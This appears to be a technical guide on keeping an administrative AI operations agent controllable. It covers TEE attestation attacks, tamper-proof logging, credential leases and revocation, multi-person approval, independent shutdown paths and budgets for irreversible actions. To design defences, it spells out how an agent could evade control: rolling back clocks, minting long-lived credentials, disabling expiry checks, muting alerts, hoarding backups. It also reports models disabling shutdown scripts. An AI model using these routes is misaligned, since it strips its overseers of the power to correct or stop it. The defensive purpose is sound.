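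A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a region of memory that the processor closes to all other software, including the operating system, and in many designs also encrypts. Some TEEs hold a single program, while newer ones, such as Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, hold an entire virtual machine. The processor can attest to what the TEE has loaded.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) appeals to the firm because the agent could administer a server without being able to read everything on it. The TEE could, for example, keep the key that tags log entries out of the agent's reach. The program that uses the key could also be small enough for people to verify, as Anderson requires. The agent could still switch off the machine, withhold events from the TEE, or send it false ones.

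In 2025, researchers published three practical ways to defeat these protections with physical access to the machine. WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail all place a small device between a memory module and its slot. The first two worked on an older type of server memory. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) attacked the newer type in *TEE.fail* with equipment costing less than $1,000, although earlier work had put the cost of such a set-up at around $170,000. They extracted the key that endorses a machine's other attestation keys, and did so on Intel machines that attestation rated as fully up to date. They could then sign reports describing unprotected software as protected.

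The weakness is that memory encryption on current server processors always turns the same data at the same address into the same encrypted text, so someone watching the memory can build a dictionary. Intel's earlier design for personal computers avoided this but protected only 512 MB, compared with up to 1 TB on servers. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel can't fix existing processors with a software update.

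Intel responded to WireTap and Battering RAM by saying that such attacks fall outside the protection it has described since 2021, though an optional mode on newer processors helps against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel took the same position on the later attack in *TEE.fail* (2025). Schneier objects in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) that physical access is exactly what this technology is supposed to resist. Intel has a fair case about what it promised, but Chuang and colleagues found services that use TEEs so that nobody has to trust the machine's owner.

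The firm has less reason to worry about someone opening its servers, because it is guarding against an agent, which can't plug in a memory device. However, an attacker could instead extract a key from their own machine and use it to sign a report for any software, and a verifier that accepts every genuine Intel machine would accept that report.

A newer attack needs no physical access. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, studied EPYC Milan, the first generation of AMD processors with SEV-SNP, and showed that someone with full administrative control of the host machine can extract the secret from which the processor derives its attestation keys. AMD had designed the keys to change with each firmware update, so that a break in old firmware wouldn't compromise newer versions, but an attacker who has the secret can forge attestation reports for any version. AMD replied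 that no action was necessary because the attack starts from a vulnerability it had already disclosed, though this doesn't help anyone who has to rely on a report from a Milan processor.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| WireTap and Battering RAM, 2025 | A device in the memory slot | Servers with the older DDR4 memory |
| TEE.fail, 2025 | A device in the memory slot and control of the operating system | Servers with DDR5 memory |
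| Shen and Qin's attack, 2026 | Administrative control of the host | AMD's EPYC Milan processors |

The operations agent has administrative control of the host on servers that the firm owns. On rented servers, the hosting company usually keeps that control, and the agent administers only the virtual machines. Renting would therefore prevent the agent from carrying out this attack, but the firm would rely more on the hosting company.

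Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for better hardware and proposes checking who looks after the machine. In TEE Anchor, an organisation that guards its machines well issues a certificate for each processor's unique identifier. The verifier first checks the ordinary attestation report, then confirms that the identifier in the report matches the one in the organisation's certificate. A report from an attacker's own machine fails, even if the attacker has stolen that machine's key, because the manufacturer's certificate ties the key to a processor the organisation has not certified. The extra check took about 5 milliseconds in tests on Intel processors, while Sakurai cites 300 to 550 milliseconds for one step of an earlier design that used a separate security chip.

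TEE Anchor assumes that attackers can't physically reach the organisation's machines. It wouldn't stop Shen and Qin's attack, because a compromised Milan processor belonging to the organisation would have the right identifier and a valid certificate. The organisation could at least revoke the certificate as soon as it learned of the problem, without waiting for the manufacturer.

### Separate accounts, write-once storage and AU-9

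Many firms can get most of the benefit without special hardware by putting a few systems under accounts that the agent doesn't control. A system is administratively separate from the agent if the agent can't log in to it, reset its passwords, change its software or grant itself permission to do any of these things. Physical separation isn't enough, because two servers in different cities are still a single root of trust if one agent administers both.

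Write-once storage is especially useful for logs. The storage company accepts new records but refuses to change or delete them before a set date. In the strictest versions, it refuses even when the customer's own administrator asks. The storage company is then the root of trust. Unlike a published head, a write-once copy of the entries lets the officer restore a log that the agent has wiped. At forty entries a minute and about 1 KB each, the firm would store roughly 21 GB a year, which is cheap. The main drawback is that if a password or a medical note gets into the log, nobody can remove it until the set date, so the firm needs to filter entries before it stores them.

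The standard security requirement here is AU-9, "Protection of Audit Information", in NIST's catalogue of safeguards. FedRAMP's *Audit and Accountability (AU)* reproduces the current text and shows which parts apply to cloud services that seek approval from the US government's FedRAMP programme. FedRAMP has three classes of requirements, of which Class D is the most demanding. AU-9 consists of a basic control and seven optional enhancements:

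| Part of AU-9 | FedRAMP classes that require it | Effect on an agent that administers the servers |
|---|---|---|
| Basic control: protect logs and logging tools from unauthorised access, change and deletion, and alert someone to violations | B, C, D | Little, because the firm has authorised the agent |
| 1. Write-once media | None | The agent can't change stored entries |
| 2. A physically separate system | D | Helps if the agent has no authority there |
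| 3. Cryptographic protection | D | Helps if the agent can't use the keys |
| 4. Log management only by some privileged users | C, D | Helps if the firm excludes the agent |
| 5. Two approvals for moving or deleting logs | None | Helps if the agent can't switch off the rule |
| 6. Read-only access for some privileged users | None | The agent can read logs for its work but not edit them |
| 7. A different operating system | None | Guards against a shared flaw, but not against an administrator of both systems |

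The basic control prohibits deletion only when it is unauthorised, so a firm could comply fully and still let its agent delete the log, because deleting old logs is part of the agent's job. Protection against the agent comes from the enhancements, but several of them work only if the firm interprets them with the agent in mind. For example, a firm could satisfy the second enhancement by copying its logs to another server, then give the agent the password to that server. Write-once media protect logs best from an administrator, but no FedRAMP class requires them.

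Two neighbouring controls would also help. One calls for analysing the text of privileged commands on a physically separate system, where the officer could review the agent's commands without its interference. The other shuts a system down, fully or partly, when logging fails and no alternative log exists. At the firm, suspending the agent would probably be enough.

NIST wrote the catalogue for organisations in general and is now adapting it to AI. *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel*, which NIST released for comment in August 2025, proposes sets of controls tailored to several uses, including single agents and groups of agents. In early 2026, NIST was still collecting feedback on an outline of one of the sets. Until NIST finishes, a firm has to decide for itself whether its agent counts as a privileged user, and it should assume that the agent does.

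### Identity and conduct

Attestation identifies software, which is most useful when someone can predict what the software will do. If the officer knows that a particular 200-line program is filtering the agent's commands, the officer can read it and learn almost everything about how it will behave. The firm could also hash a model's weights and confirm that they match the ones its principals approved, but the same weights can produce careful maintenance in response to one support ticket and a harmful change in response to another. Attestation would probably have found nothing wrong with the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, because OpenAI had meant to run those models.

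A matching hash rules out some problems, such as an attacker having replaced the model. But if the model runs at an outside provider, the firm can check this only if the provider offers attestation. The firm should therefore attest the simple programs around the agent first, especially the one that signs log entries and any filter on the agent's commands.

### The power of whoever holds the root

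Whoever holds a root of trust has power over everyone who relies on it. Sakurai notes that a processor's manufacturer knows the attestation key or the secret behind it. In principle, then, the manufacturer could vouch for an unprotected machine. The hosting company could cut off the firm's servers or delete its snapshots. Browser makers can push updates that remove a certificate authority, forcing sites that use it to find another. DigiNotar was also a root, and a single intruder there exposed people in a country where the company had no particular role.

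A person inside the firm who has sole authority over the root of trust can entrench themselves there, even though an agent without that authority can't. If only the security officer can log in to the hosting account and the log archive, the officer could lock out the head of operations or conceal a mistake by blaming the agent. If the officer leaves or loses the password, the firm could lose its means of correcting the agent, even if the agent has done nothing.

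The firm can limit this power by choosing root holders with different interests and by splitting the most dangerous permissions between people. It can also have the hosting company send a record of every login and change directly to both principals, so that neither can use the account without the other finding out.

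## Credentials that expire and shutdown paths the agent does not control

Deleting the agent's account prevents new logins, but it may not revoke permissions that the agent obtained or passed on before the deletion.

### What survives a deleted account

When an agent logs in, the credential service usually issues an access token, a piece of data that other services accept in place of a password. Many tokens are self-contained, meaning they hold the agent's identity, its permissions, an expiry time and the credential service's signature. A mail server that receives such a token checks the signature and expiry time but doesn't contact the credential service, so it accepts an unexpired token even after the agent's account has been deleted. If the officer deletes the account at 10:00, a one-hour token issued at 9:50 still works until 10:50.

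A reference token avoids this delay because it points to a record at the credential service, and deleting that record ends the permission at once. But every service then has to look up each token, so work stops whenever the credential service is down.

Tokens are only part of what can remain:

| What remains | Why it still works | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-contained token | Services check it without asking the credential service | Its expiry time |
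| Sub-agent's key | It belongs to a different account | Cancelling that key too |
| Key for an outside service | The outside service keeps its own list | Cancelling it there |
| Running program | It may have checked its permissions only at the start | Ending the program |
| Scheduled job | It may run under a system account | Removing the job |

NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post on agent identity, says that giving an agent a long-lived key is often the fastest way to get a trial working. It also warns that agents may find orphaned credentials, which nobody manages any more, and use them to gain more authority.

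### Revocation and leases

Revocation means cancelling authority before it would otherwise end. A principal has to notice a problem, reach the credential service and order the revocation, which then has to take effect at every service that accepts the agent's tokens. If any of these steps fails, the agent keeps some authority.

*Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes a standard request that cancels all of a user's tokens. The credential service must cancel refresh tokens, which are longer-lived credentials that a program exchanges for new access tokens. It should also cancel the access tokens, but because this isn't always feasible, it may report success without doing so. The success reply means only that revocation has begun, so an officer who receives it shouldn't assume that the agent has lost its access. The service can send a later message confirming that revocation is complete,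 but this is optional.

A lease is authority that ends at a set time unless someone renews it, whereas revocable authority continues until someone withdraws it. The term comes from *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989), which credits earlier systems with similar time limits. The paper addressed a problem with shared files. Workstations kept local copies of files from a central server, and a copy went out of date when someone changed the original. The server could request approval from each workstation before a change, but a crashed workstation would never reply.

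Their server therefore gave the workstation a lease on a file for a limited time, such as ten seconds, and could not change the file during that time without the workstation's approval. If the workstation didn't respond, the server waited for the lease to end and then made the change. With the patterns of file use that Gray and Cheriton measured, ten-second leases produced only 4.5 per cent more server traffic than leases that never expired.

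A server that crashes and forgets which leases it has granted can recover by waiting for the length of its longest lease. An officer who can't revoke the agent's credentials because they don't know which ones it has handed out could use the same method. If every credential is a lease that nobody can now renew, all of them will have expired after the longest term.

However, Gray and Cheriton relied on each workstation to stop using its copy when the lease ended, and their guarantee doesn't cover every kind of misbehaviour. An agent might keep using an expired credential, so the service that receives the credential has to check the expiry time itself.

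### How much authority remains

Suppose the agent's credential lasts 15 minutes, and the clocks of the credential service and the services that accept it differ by at most 30 seconds. In the worst case, the officer blocks renewal just after the agent has renewed. The credential then has 15 minutes left, and a service with a slow clock accepts it for another 30 seconds. The agent therefore keeps its authority for at most 15.5 minutes, enough time for 155 more actions at ten a minute.

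| Lease | Longest remaining authority | Actions at ten a minute | Renewals a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1.5 minutes | 15 | 1,440 |
| 15 minutes | 15.5 minutes | 155 | 96 |
| 1 hour | 60.5 minutes | 605 | 24 |
| 1 day | 24 hours and 30 seconds | 14,405 | 1 |

A lease limits how long the agent can act but not how much harm it does, since one of the 155 actions could delete a backup. The time limit also fails if the agent can exchange its lease for a credential that lasts longer. If it obtains a one-hour token in the last minute of a 15-minute lease, it can act for up to about 75 minutes after its last renewal, so the credential service should never issue a token that outlasts the lease.

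*Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025), draft NIST guidance for US agencies and their cloud providers, recommends that access tokens last no more than an hour, and less where the risk is higher. According to the guidance, one compromised identity often has many valid access tokens, and cancelling them all may be technically impossible when services check tokens on their own.

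Very short leases make the agent depend on the renewal service. If the agent renews when half its time is left, a 15-minute lease can survive an outage of about seven minutes, and a one-hour lease about half an hour. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) argues that automatic renewal of short-lived credentials removes the risk of downtime from expiry. Automatic renewal does prevent downtime when somebody forgets to renew a credential, but a long outage of the renewal service would now stop the agent too.

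### Who renews the lease

Nobody can carefully review 96 renewals a day. NIST warns that people who receive too many requests learn to click "allow" without thinking, and that attackers already exploit this habit by flooding users with login prompts.

The firm could instead have a program renew the 15-minute credential automatically, but only while a 24-hour mandate from the principals is in force. The agent would lose its authority within 15.5 minutes if the principals withdrew the mandate, and within about a day if they were locked out or forgot to renew it. They might issue a longer mandate on Fridays to cover the weekend, accepting that a problem on Saturday could last until Monday if nobody withdrew the mandate.

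Automatic renewal can also include checks. Kasselman and colleagues describe systems that examine an agent's software, settings and surroundings before issuing each new credential. The firm could refuse renewal if the agent fails this attestation or if its log no longer matches the last published head. The agent would then lose its authority even if nobody was reading the alerts.

### What defeats a lease

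An agent that can issue its own credentials can give itself one that lasts ten years. A copy of the key that signs tokens is nearly as useful, because services will accept any token signed with that key until they stop trusting it. Galluzzo and Regenscheid recommend using a signing key for at most 30 days if a cloud provider's customers share it, three months if it serves one customer, and a year if an organisation runs the system on its own premises. At a firm that runs its own credential service, an agent with a stolen key could therefore keep its access for a year, even if tokens normally expire after 15 minutes. Withdrawing the key ends that access, but it also invalidates everyone else's tokens.

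Letting an agent control the clock is just as dangerous. In Gray and Cheriton's system, a workstation with a slow clock could keep using a lease that had ended, while a fast clock only caused extra renewals. Similarly, if an agent sets a server's clock back ten minutes every ten minutes, its credential never expires on that server. It could also set the clock forward to make the officer's credentials expire early.

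If the agent can approve its own renewal, the lease doesn't limit its access, so the approval has to go from the principal's own device to the credential service. Kasselman and colleagues similarly hold that a confirmation in the agent's own interface isn't enough, and that the service issuing permissions must make the final decision. They also require that the language model have no access to the agent's credentials, so that planted text can't cause it to reveal them. This is hard to guarantee at the firm, because the model can request commands on the machine where the harness keeps its keys.

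The firm's agent can more simply get around a lease on the servers it administers by switching off the expiry check. Leases work best when somebody else enforces them, such as the bank, the hosting company or the model provider. If the harness's key for the model provider expires, the agent's loop stops at the next request to the model, but scripts the agent has already scheduled continue to run.

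### Approval by several people

Whoever controls renewal has considerable power over the firm. A k-of-n rule divides that power by giving shares to n people and requiring at least k of them to act together. In 1979, the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to do this with a secret, such as an emergency password.

Suppose the secret is 7 and any two of three people should be able to recover it. Someone chooses a random slope, say 4, and draws the line y = 7 + 4x, which has a height of 7 at x = 0. The three people receive the heights at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 11, 15 and 19. The first and third can see that the line rises by 8 in two steps, or 4 a step, so its height at x = 0 is 11 − 4 = 7. The first person alone has one point, and a line through that point could have any height at x = 0.

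Requiring three people takes a curve that three points determine, and requiring k people takes a curve that k points determine. Real systems calculate with remainders after division by a large prime, so that fewer than k shares give no information about the secret.

Whoever runs the computer that combines the shares has the whole secret. Shamir's method therefore suits an emergency password that the firm uses once and then replaces, and people should combine the shares on a machine the agent doesn't administer. For daily renewals or changes to the shutdown path, it is better for the credential service or hosting company to require k separate signatures, so that nobody holds a complete key.

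A high threshold protects against capture by a few people but makes paralysis more likely. Suppose that each of five people has a 10 per cent chance of being unreachable, and that an attacker has a 5 per cent chance of having obtained any one person's share, all independently:

| Approvals required | Chance that too few people are reachable | Chance that an attacker has enough shares |
|---|---|---|
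| 1 of 5 | 0.001% | 23% |
| 2 of 5 | 0.05% | 2% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| 4 of 5 | 8% | 0.003% |
| 5 of 5 | 41% | Under 0.0001% |

The real risks are probably higher, because people go on holiday at the same time and one fraudulent message can fool several of them. If the agent administers all five people's phones, the five people offer little more protection than one would.

The agent stops if too few people can renew its mandate, but it keeps running if too few can order a shutdown. The firm could therefore let any one of the five stop the agent, require two to renew its mandate or open the emergency account, and require four to change the shutdown path. Given the figures above, the daily renewal would fail by chance about once every six years.

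If any of the five people can stop the agent alone, an attacker who deceives one of them could shut down the firm's operations. Parecki notes that a service for cancelling all of a user's tokens creates a similar opportunity for sabotage. Restarting the agent should require more approvals than stopping it, and the firm should be able to manage without the agent in the meantime.

### An independent way to stop the agent

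Some of the models in Palisade's tests disabled a shutdown script that they could reach. A shutdown path for an administrative agent should therefore start and end outside the systems it administers. At the firm, the officer might proceed as follows:

1. Log in to the hosting account from a device the agent doesn't administer, with a credential reserved for this purpose.
2. Block renewal of the agent's credentials, including its key for the model provider.
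3. Cut off the servers' network connection or power.
4. Wait until the longest remaining lease has expired.
5. Confirm from outside that the work has stopped, and watch for a restart.

Cutting the power stops every program on the servers. It also erases memory, which may contain evidence, and can interrupt a database in the middle of a change. Cutting the network preserves memory and prevents programs from reaching other systems, but a job that deletes local files will continue. An officer who suspects log tampering may prefer to cut the network first, while one who sees backups disappearing should cut the power.

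For the final check, the officer can ask the hosting company about traffic, the model provider about requests and the bank about payments. An hour without activity doesn't show that the agent has stopped, because a job may run only once a night. Pirch and colleagues list scheduled jobs and "heartbeats" (periodic wake-up signals) among the events that can start an agent's loop, so a harness left on the server may resume work without a request from anyone. Waiting long enough to cover every possible schedule could take a month or more, so it is usually faster to rebuild the servers from a trusted copy and restore scheduled jobs one at a time, after someone has read them.

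The shutdown path also needs regular tests, because ordinary changes can break it. If the chance of a break is 2 per cent each month, the path has about a 22 per cent chance of being broken after a year without a test. Monthly tests and prompt repairs would keep that chance at about 2 per cent. A useful test stops the real agent with the real credentials and follows all five steps. A drill that only checks that the password works would miss a job that restarts the harness. The principals should also vary the test date and keep it out of any calendar the agent can read. Otherwise, the agent might prepare, and the result would reveal little about an unexpected shutdown.

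### When stopping the agent causes harm

Stopping an agent with administrative privileges can do serious damage. Payroll may be half finished, a database may be partway through an upgrade, and there may be nobody to restart a failed service. An officer who knows this will hesitate to stop the agent, and the delay may do more harm than the interruption would have.

The best reply is to prepare a fallback before the agent starts work. For payroll, the bank could repeat last month's payments while staff sort out the differences. A short script could restart essential services from a fixed list that excludes the agent's harness. Most software updates can wait a few days. During a database migration, operators could require the agent to keep the old database usable until the new one passes its checks, so that an interruption at any point leaves one working copy.

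A fallback also lets the officer act with less certainty. Suppose that stopping an agent costs the firm $50,000, whether or not the agent has been hijacked, and that stopping a hijacked agent prevents a $200,000 loss. A stop is then worthwhile only if the chance of a hijacking is above 25 per cent. If a fallback reduces the cost of a stop to $2,000, the threshold falls to 1 per cent, and the officer can act on reasonable suspicion without waiting for proof.

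The officer might instead give the agent a final 20-minute lease, limited to finishing payroll. This is sensible when the principals are retiring an agent they still trust. But if an attacker controls the agent, the lease gives the attacker another 20 minutes with the payroll system. The firm should decide in advance which jobs qualify for extra time and when to refuse it.

The people who run the fallback need practice, and they need their own credentials and instructions, stored where the agent can't change them. A second agent could take over some of the work, but if it runs on the same model, the same thing may mislead both. Some work may happen too fast for any person or simple program to take over. In that case, the principals have to decide before deployment whether they can accept an agent they can't stop without causing harm.

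### Article 14 and the identity standards

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to intervene in its operation or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure. The procedure must allow the system to "come to a halt in a safe state", which seems to require some kind of fallback for an administrative agent. Overseers must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the system's output.

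The stop clause doesn't require the button to be outside the system's control, or specify how often anyone must test it or how to prevent a restart. A button on a server that the agent administers could satisfy the wording until the agent changed the button. According to Zhao, the oversight duties take effect on the same dates as the Act's logging rule, starting in December 2027. Like that rule, they may not apply to the firm's agent.

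Identity standards are more specific about granting and withdrawing authority, but most of the work on agents is unfinished. The draft by Kasselman and colleagues, which an IETF working group adopted and replaced with AIMS, requires every agent credential to have an expiry time and recommends a short one. It rejects fixed keys as agent identity because they are usually long-lived and hard to replace. Services can choose to subscribe to notices about revoked sessions or increased risk, and must stop accepting the affected tokens when they receive one. A service that hasn't subscribed may keep accepting a token until it expires.

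NIST has not yet settled how to manage agents' keys. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) asks the public how organisations should issue, update and revoke them. It suggests SCIM, an existing standard for managing accounts across many systems, as one way to create and remove agent identities. SCIM could save an administrator from deleting an agent's accounts one by one, but it doesn't handle authorisation, so tokens and running jobs would still have to be dealt with separately. The NCCoE project page, *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, lists the project as still seeking comments.

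## Limits on irreversible actions

Even if the principals withdraw the agent's credentials and stop it on time, they may be unable to restore what it has already changed. Suppose the agent deletes the only copy of the payroll records at 10:00, an alert reaches the security officer at 10:01, and the officer stops the agent at 10:05. Faster detection might have saved other files but not the payroll records, so a safeguard against this kind of harm has to work before the agent acts.

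Agents rarely come with a way to undo their work. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works. Even fewer had a way to undo effects on the outside world, such as a payment. *Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that an operator can always roll back the text an agent is working from, but can only partly reverse the agent's effects on the world.

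### The value of waiting

Economists can calculate the value of avoiding an irreversible step. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered whether to develop a wilderness when nobody yet knows how valuable it will be if preserved. Development is permanent, but a preserved wilderness can still be developed later. If people expect to learn more later, preservation therefore has an extra value, even for someone who doesn't mind risk. Economists call this quasi-option value.

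Suppose the firm's agent has moved payroll to a new database and proposes deleting the old one. Deleting it now would save $3,000 in storage, or $2,500 if the firm waits a month. There is a 10 per cent chance that the new database lacks records that would cost $20,000 to rebuild without the old one. The next payroll run, due within the month, will reveal any missing records.

| Plan | Expected value |
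|---|---|
| Delete now | $3,000 − 0.1 × $20,000 = $1,000 |
| Wait a month, then delete regardless | $2,500 − 0.1 × $20,000 = $500 |
| Wait a month, then delete only if payroll ran correctly | 0.9 × $2,500 = $2,250 |

The third plan is better than the first two, but someone who ignored the chance to learn would compare only those two and delete the database now. The quasi-option value is $1,750, the difference between the second and third plans, because they differ only in whether the firm uses what it learns.

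That value disappears if the firm doesn't learn about the fault in time. If the agent has muted the payroll check, waiting is worth only $500, and the firm would do better to delete the database now. Weak monitoring therefore makes every other precaution less valuable.

### Measuring lost options in AI

AI researchers have tried to make agents keep options open without listing every kind of damage in advance. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the agent's reward:

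total reward = task reward − β × deviation from a baseline

The number β sets how heavily the agent is penalized for side effects. An agent making an omelette should still break the eggs, because the reward outweighs the penalty, but it should walk around a vase if the detour loses little reward.

A simple measure of deviation is whether the agent can still return to the baseline state. This measure gives the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. Relative reachability instead measures how much harder it has become, on average, to reach each possible state. Suppose an agent could have reached all 100 possible configurations of a server if it had done nothing. If it deletes a temporary file and can still reach 99, the penalty is 0.01. If it deletes a backup and can reach only 60, the penalty is 0.4.

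If the baseline is the agent's starting state, the agent has a reason to stop other people from making irreversible changes. In one test, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer, and an agent with this baseline takes the dish off the belt so that nobody can eat it. An operations agent might similarly prevent the officer from deleting an old account. If the baseline is instead what would have happened if the agent had never acted, the agent may earn a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt and then put the vase back so that it breaks. Krakovna and colleagues avoid both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment, and by including delayed effects.

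Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, start from the problem of correction. Designers can fix a badly specified goal, but the fix is futile if the agent has already made the right goal unachievable. Their method gives the agent a set of extra goals and penalises changes in how well it could pursue each one:

penalty = sum over the extra goals of |value after the action − value after doing nothing|

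The extra goals can be random. In one of their tests, five random goals were enough to prevent the side effect.

The vertical bars make the penalty two-sided, so gains count as much as losses. Suppose an agent will be shut down unless it disables its off switch. Disabling the switch lets it pursue all of its extra goals, none of which it could pursue if it did nothing. A measure that counts only losses gives a penalty of zero, because the agent has lost no options. Turner and colleagues tested this in a small grid world. The agent with the two-sided penalty left the switch alone, while agents penalised only for losses, including one that used relative reachability, disabled it. A version of their own method that looked only one step ahead also disabled it. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) has since adopted the two-sided penalty for overseeing AI systems.

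These measures have a drawback for the firm because they track what the agent can still do. If the agent moves the only backup into a store that it alone can open, the principals can no longer restore anything without its help. Neither measure would register much of a loss, because the agent can still restore everything. The experiments also used tiny worlds whose states a program could list, which is impossible for a firm's servers.

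### Five classes of reversibility

A cruder approach is to sort actions by how far someone can undo them. In classical planning theory, as *POLAR* (2026) explains, an action is reversible if some sequence of later actions restores the initial state. That definition leaves out who can carry out the sequence and what happens in the meantime. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, include both in a scheme of five classes, each with a default rule for agents:

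| Class | What recovery takes | Default rule | Example at the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0: no effect | Nothing, as the action changes nothing outside | Act | Reading a server's disk usage |
| R1: restorable | Writing back a saved earlier state | Act, then notify | Editing a private file after saving a copy |
| R2: compensable | A known further step with a limited cost | Ask, or use an approved budget | Renting a server that the firm can cancel for a fee |
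| R3: hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time | Changing who can log in |
| R4: irreversible | Nothing works | Never act alone | Emailing salaries to an outsider |

An action is assigned the highest class of any of its effects, and an unrecognised action counts as R4. A principal can still explicitly authorise an R4 action.

R1 requires exact restoration, which has three conditions:

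1. Someone or something has recorded the earlier state in full.
2. The principal can already write that state back without another person's help.
3. Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

An audit log may meet only the first condition. The officer might see in the log that the alert threshold used to be 5 but lack permission to change it back.

Exact restoration gets harder over time because people build on the changed state. Waghmare and Sufi edited test files, had someone else edit them afterwards, and then restored the saved copies. In all eight cases, the restoration erased the later work. A method that compared three versions of each file removed the first edit and kept the later one when the two were in different paragraphs. When both edits were on the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to resolve. If the firm's agent altered the payroll rules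 in March and the officer finds out in June, restoring an old copy would also erase three months of legitimate changes.

### Changes that look reversible

Almost any setting is easy to change back in the technical sense. The agent can raise the alert threshold for new administrator accounts from 5 to 50 and lower it again a second later. For the principals, however, the change can be irreversible in practice if it breaks one of the three conditions:

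- If the agent also clears the settings history, nobody knows what the old threshold was. This is a small problem for one number and a large one for 300 alert rules.
- If the agent also removes the officer's permission to edit alert rules, the officer knows the old value but can't restore it.
- If an outsider uses the quiet period to create an account and copy customer data, restoring the threshold won't recall the data.

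Waghmare and Sufi cover part of this, because R3 includes all changes to access and credentials. But they judge whether an action is restorable by the authority and recovery tools of the "principal", meaning whoever is acting. If the agent is acting, an action may count as restorable because the agent could reverse it. A change to an alert rule, with the old value saved, would probably be R1, so the agent could make the change and then send a notice, possibly through the alert system it had just quietened.

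The firm should therefore class each action twice, by whether its *human* principals can undo it and by how it affects their means of correction. The two answers often differ:

| Action | Can the principals undo it? | Effect on correction | Sensible rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete temporary files | No | None | Act |
| Send customers a newsletter | No | None | Ask |
| Raise the threshold for low disk space | Yes | Very slight | Act, then notify |
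| Raise the threshold for new administrator accounts | Yes, if they notice | Weakens noticing | Ask |
| Remove the officer's right to restore backups | Not without the agent | May remove the last clean path | Refuse, or require several approvals |

A rule based only on reversibility would have the officer reviewing temporary files and newsletters, and might let the fourth change through. The second classification also catches changes that are harmless in themselves but make later mistakes permanent. Losing the right to restore backups does the firm no immediate harm, but every bad deletion the agent makes afterwards is irreversible.

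### Single limits and running totals

Suppose the firm scores each action from 0 to 1 by how much lasting damage it does to the means of correction. No action may score more than 0.3 without approval, and the total since the last review may not exceed 0.6. Over a few weeks the agent proposes five changes, each scored at 0.15:

| Change | Score | Single limit of 0.3 | Running total | Total limit of 0.6 |
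|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep logs for 300 days instead of 365 | 0.15 | Passes | 0.15 | Passes |
| Raise the alert threshold for new accounts | 0.15 | Passes | 0.30 | Passes |
| Give the restart program its own administrator account | 0.15 | Passes | 0.45 | Passes |
| Move the restore instructions into the agent's notes | 0.15 | Passes | 0.60 | Passes |
| Replace the officer's recovery number with the switchboard's | 0.15 | Passes | 0.75 | Stops |

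Each change uses only half of the single limit, so this limit would not stop the agent no matter how many such changes it made. The total limit stops the fifth change, and the officer can then review all five together.

*The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes a budget for irreversible actions by military agents. Each action gets an irreversibility score between 0 and 1, and the agent pauses for human authorisation when its total reaches a limit set by the commander. A group of agents also has a shared limit. In a worked example, eight surveillance drones have a budget of 5 each but only 25 between them, so they can't all use their full budgets.

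Adding scores can still miss the worst combinations. When the firm moved to rented servers, the single sign-on and the switchboard number together left the principals no clean path, though either change alone would have left one. If each change scored 0.15, the total would be only 0.30. The firm should instead score each change against the system as it stands at the time, so that the second change would get the maximum score for removing the last path.

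A budget that refills each month would also let the agent make four such changes every month. Refilling makes sense for temporary harm, such as a day of slow service, but a shortened log is still shortened when the next month begins. Points for lasting damage should count against the budget until someone other than the agent confirms that the damage has been repaired or the principals knowingly accept it.

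### A budget shared by fifty agents

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, work out how such a limit could operate when many agents act at once. The budget covers the loss expected to remain after every available recovery. A trusted program outside the agents keeps an account, or ledger, for each agent, for each workflow (a group of agents on one job) and for the whole firm. Before an action takes effect, the program makes a reservation:

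1. It looks up a charge for the action, which never comes from the agent itself.
2. It adds the charge to what each of the three ledgers has already reserved or spent.
3. If any sum would exceed that ledger's budget, it refuses the action.
4. Otherwise, it reserves the charge in all three ledgers and issues a receipt.

If the action goes ahead, the program converts the reservation into spending. If the action is cancelled, the program releases the money.

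The program carries out steps 2 to 4 as one indivisible operation. Suppose the firm has used $242,000 of a $250,000 budget, and two agents each request an action with a $5,200 charge. Either request alone would fit within the budget, bringing the total to $247,200. If the program checked both requests before recording either, it would approve both and the total would reach $252,400. Because the operation is indivisible, the program records the first request before it checks the second, so the second fails.

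In the simulation, fifty purchasing agents could each place orders of up to $50,000, and the firm would tolerate at most $250,000 in unrecoverable losses a day. On average, 25 per cent of an order's value was unrecoverable, but the program counted 52 per cent against the daily limit, a loss that only one order in twenty would exceed. Partway through, news of rising prices made every agent a hundred times as likely to propose a purchase.

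With only local checks on each order, every order was within the rules, yet the fleet exceeded the firm's limit in all 300 runs. The average loss was 2.4 times the limit, or about $600,000. With the shared budget, no run exceeded it. The gap widened with the number of agents:

| Agents | Loss with local checks, relative to the limit | Loss with the shared budget |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Within the limit | About 0.48 |
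| 50 | 2.4 | About 0.48 |
| 200 | 9.7 | About 0.48 |
| 1,000 | 48 | About 0.48 |

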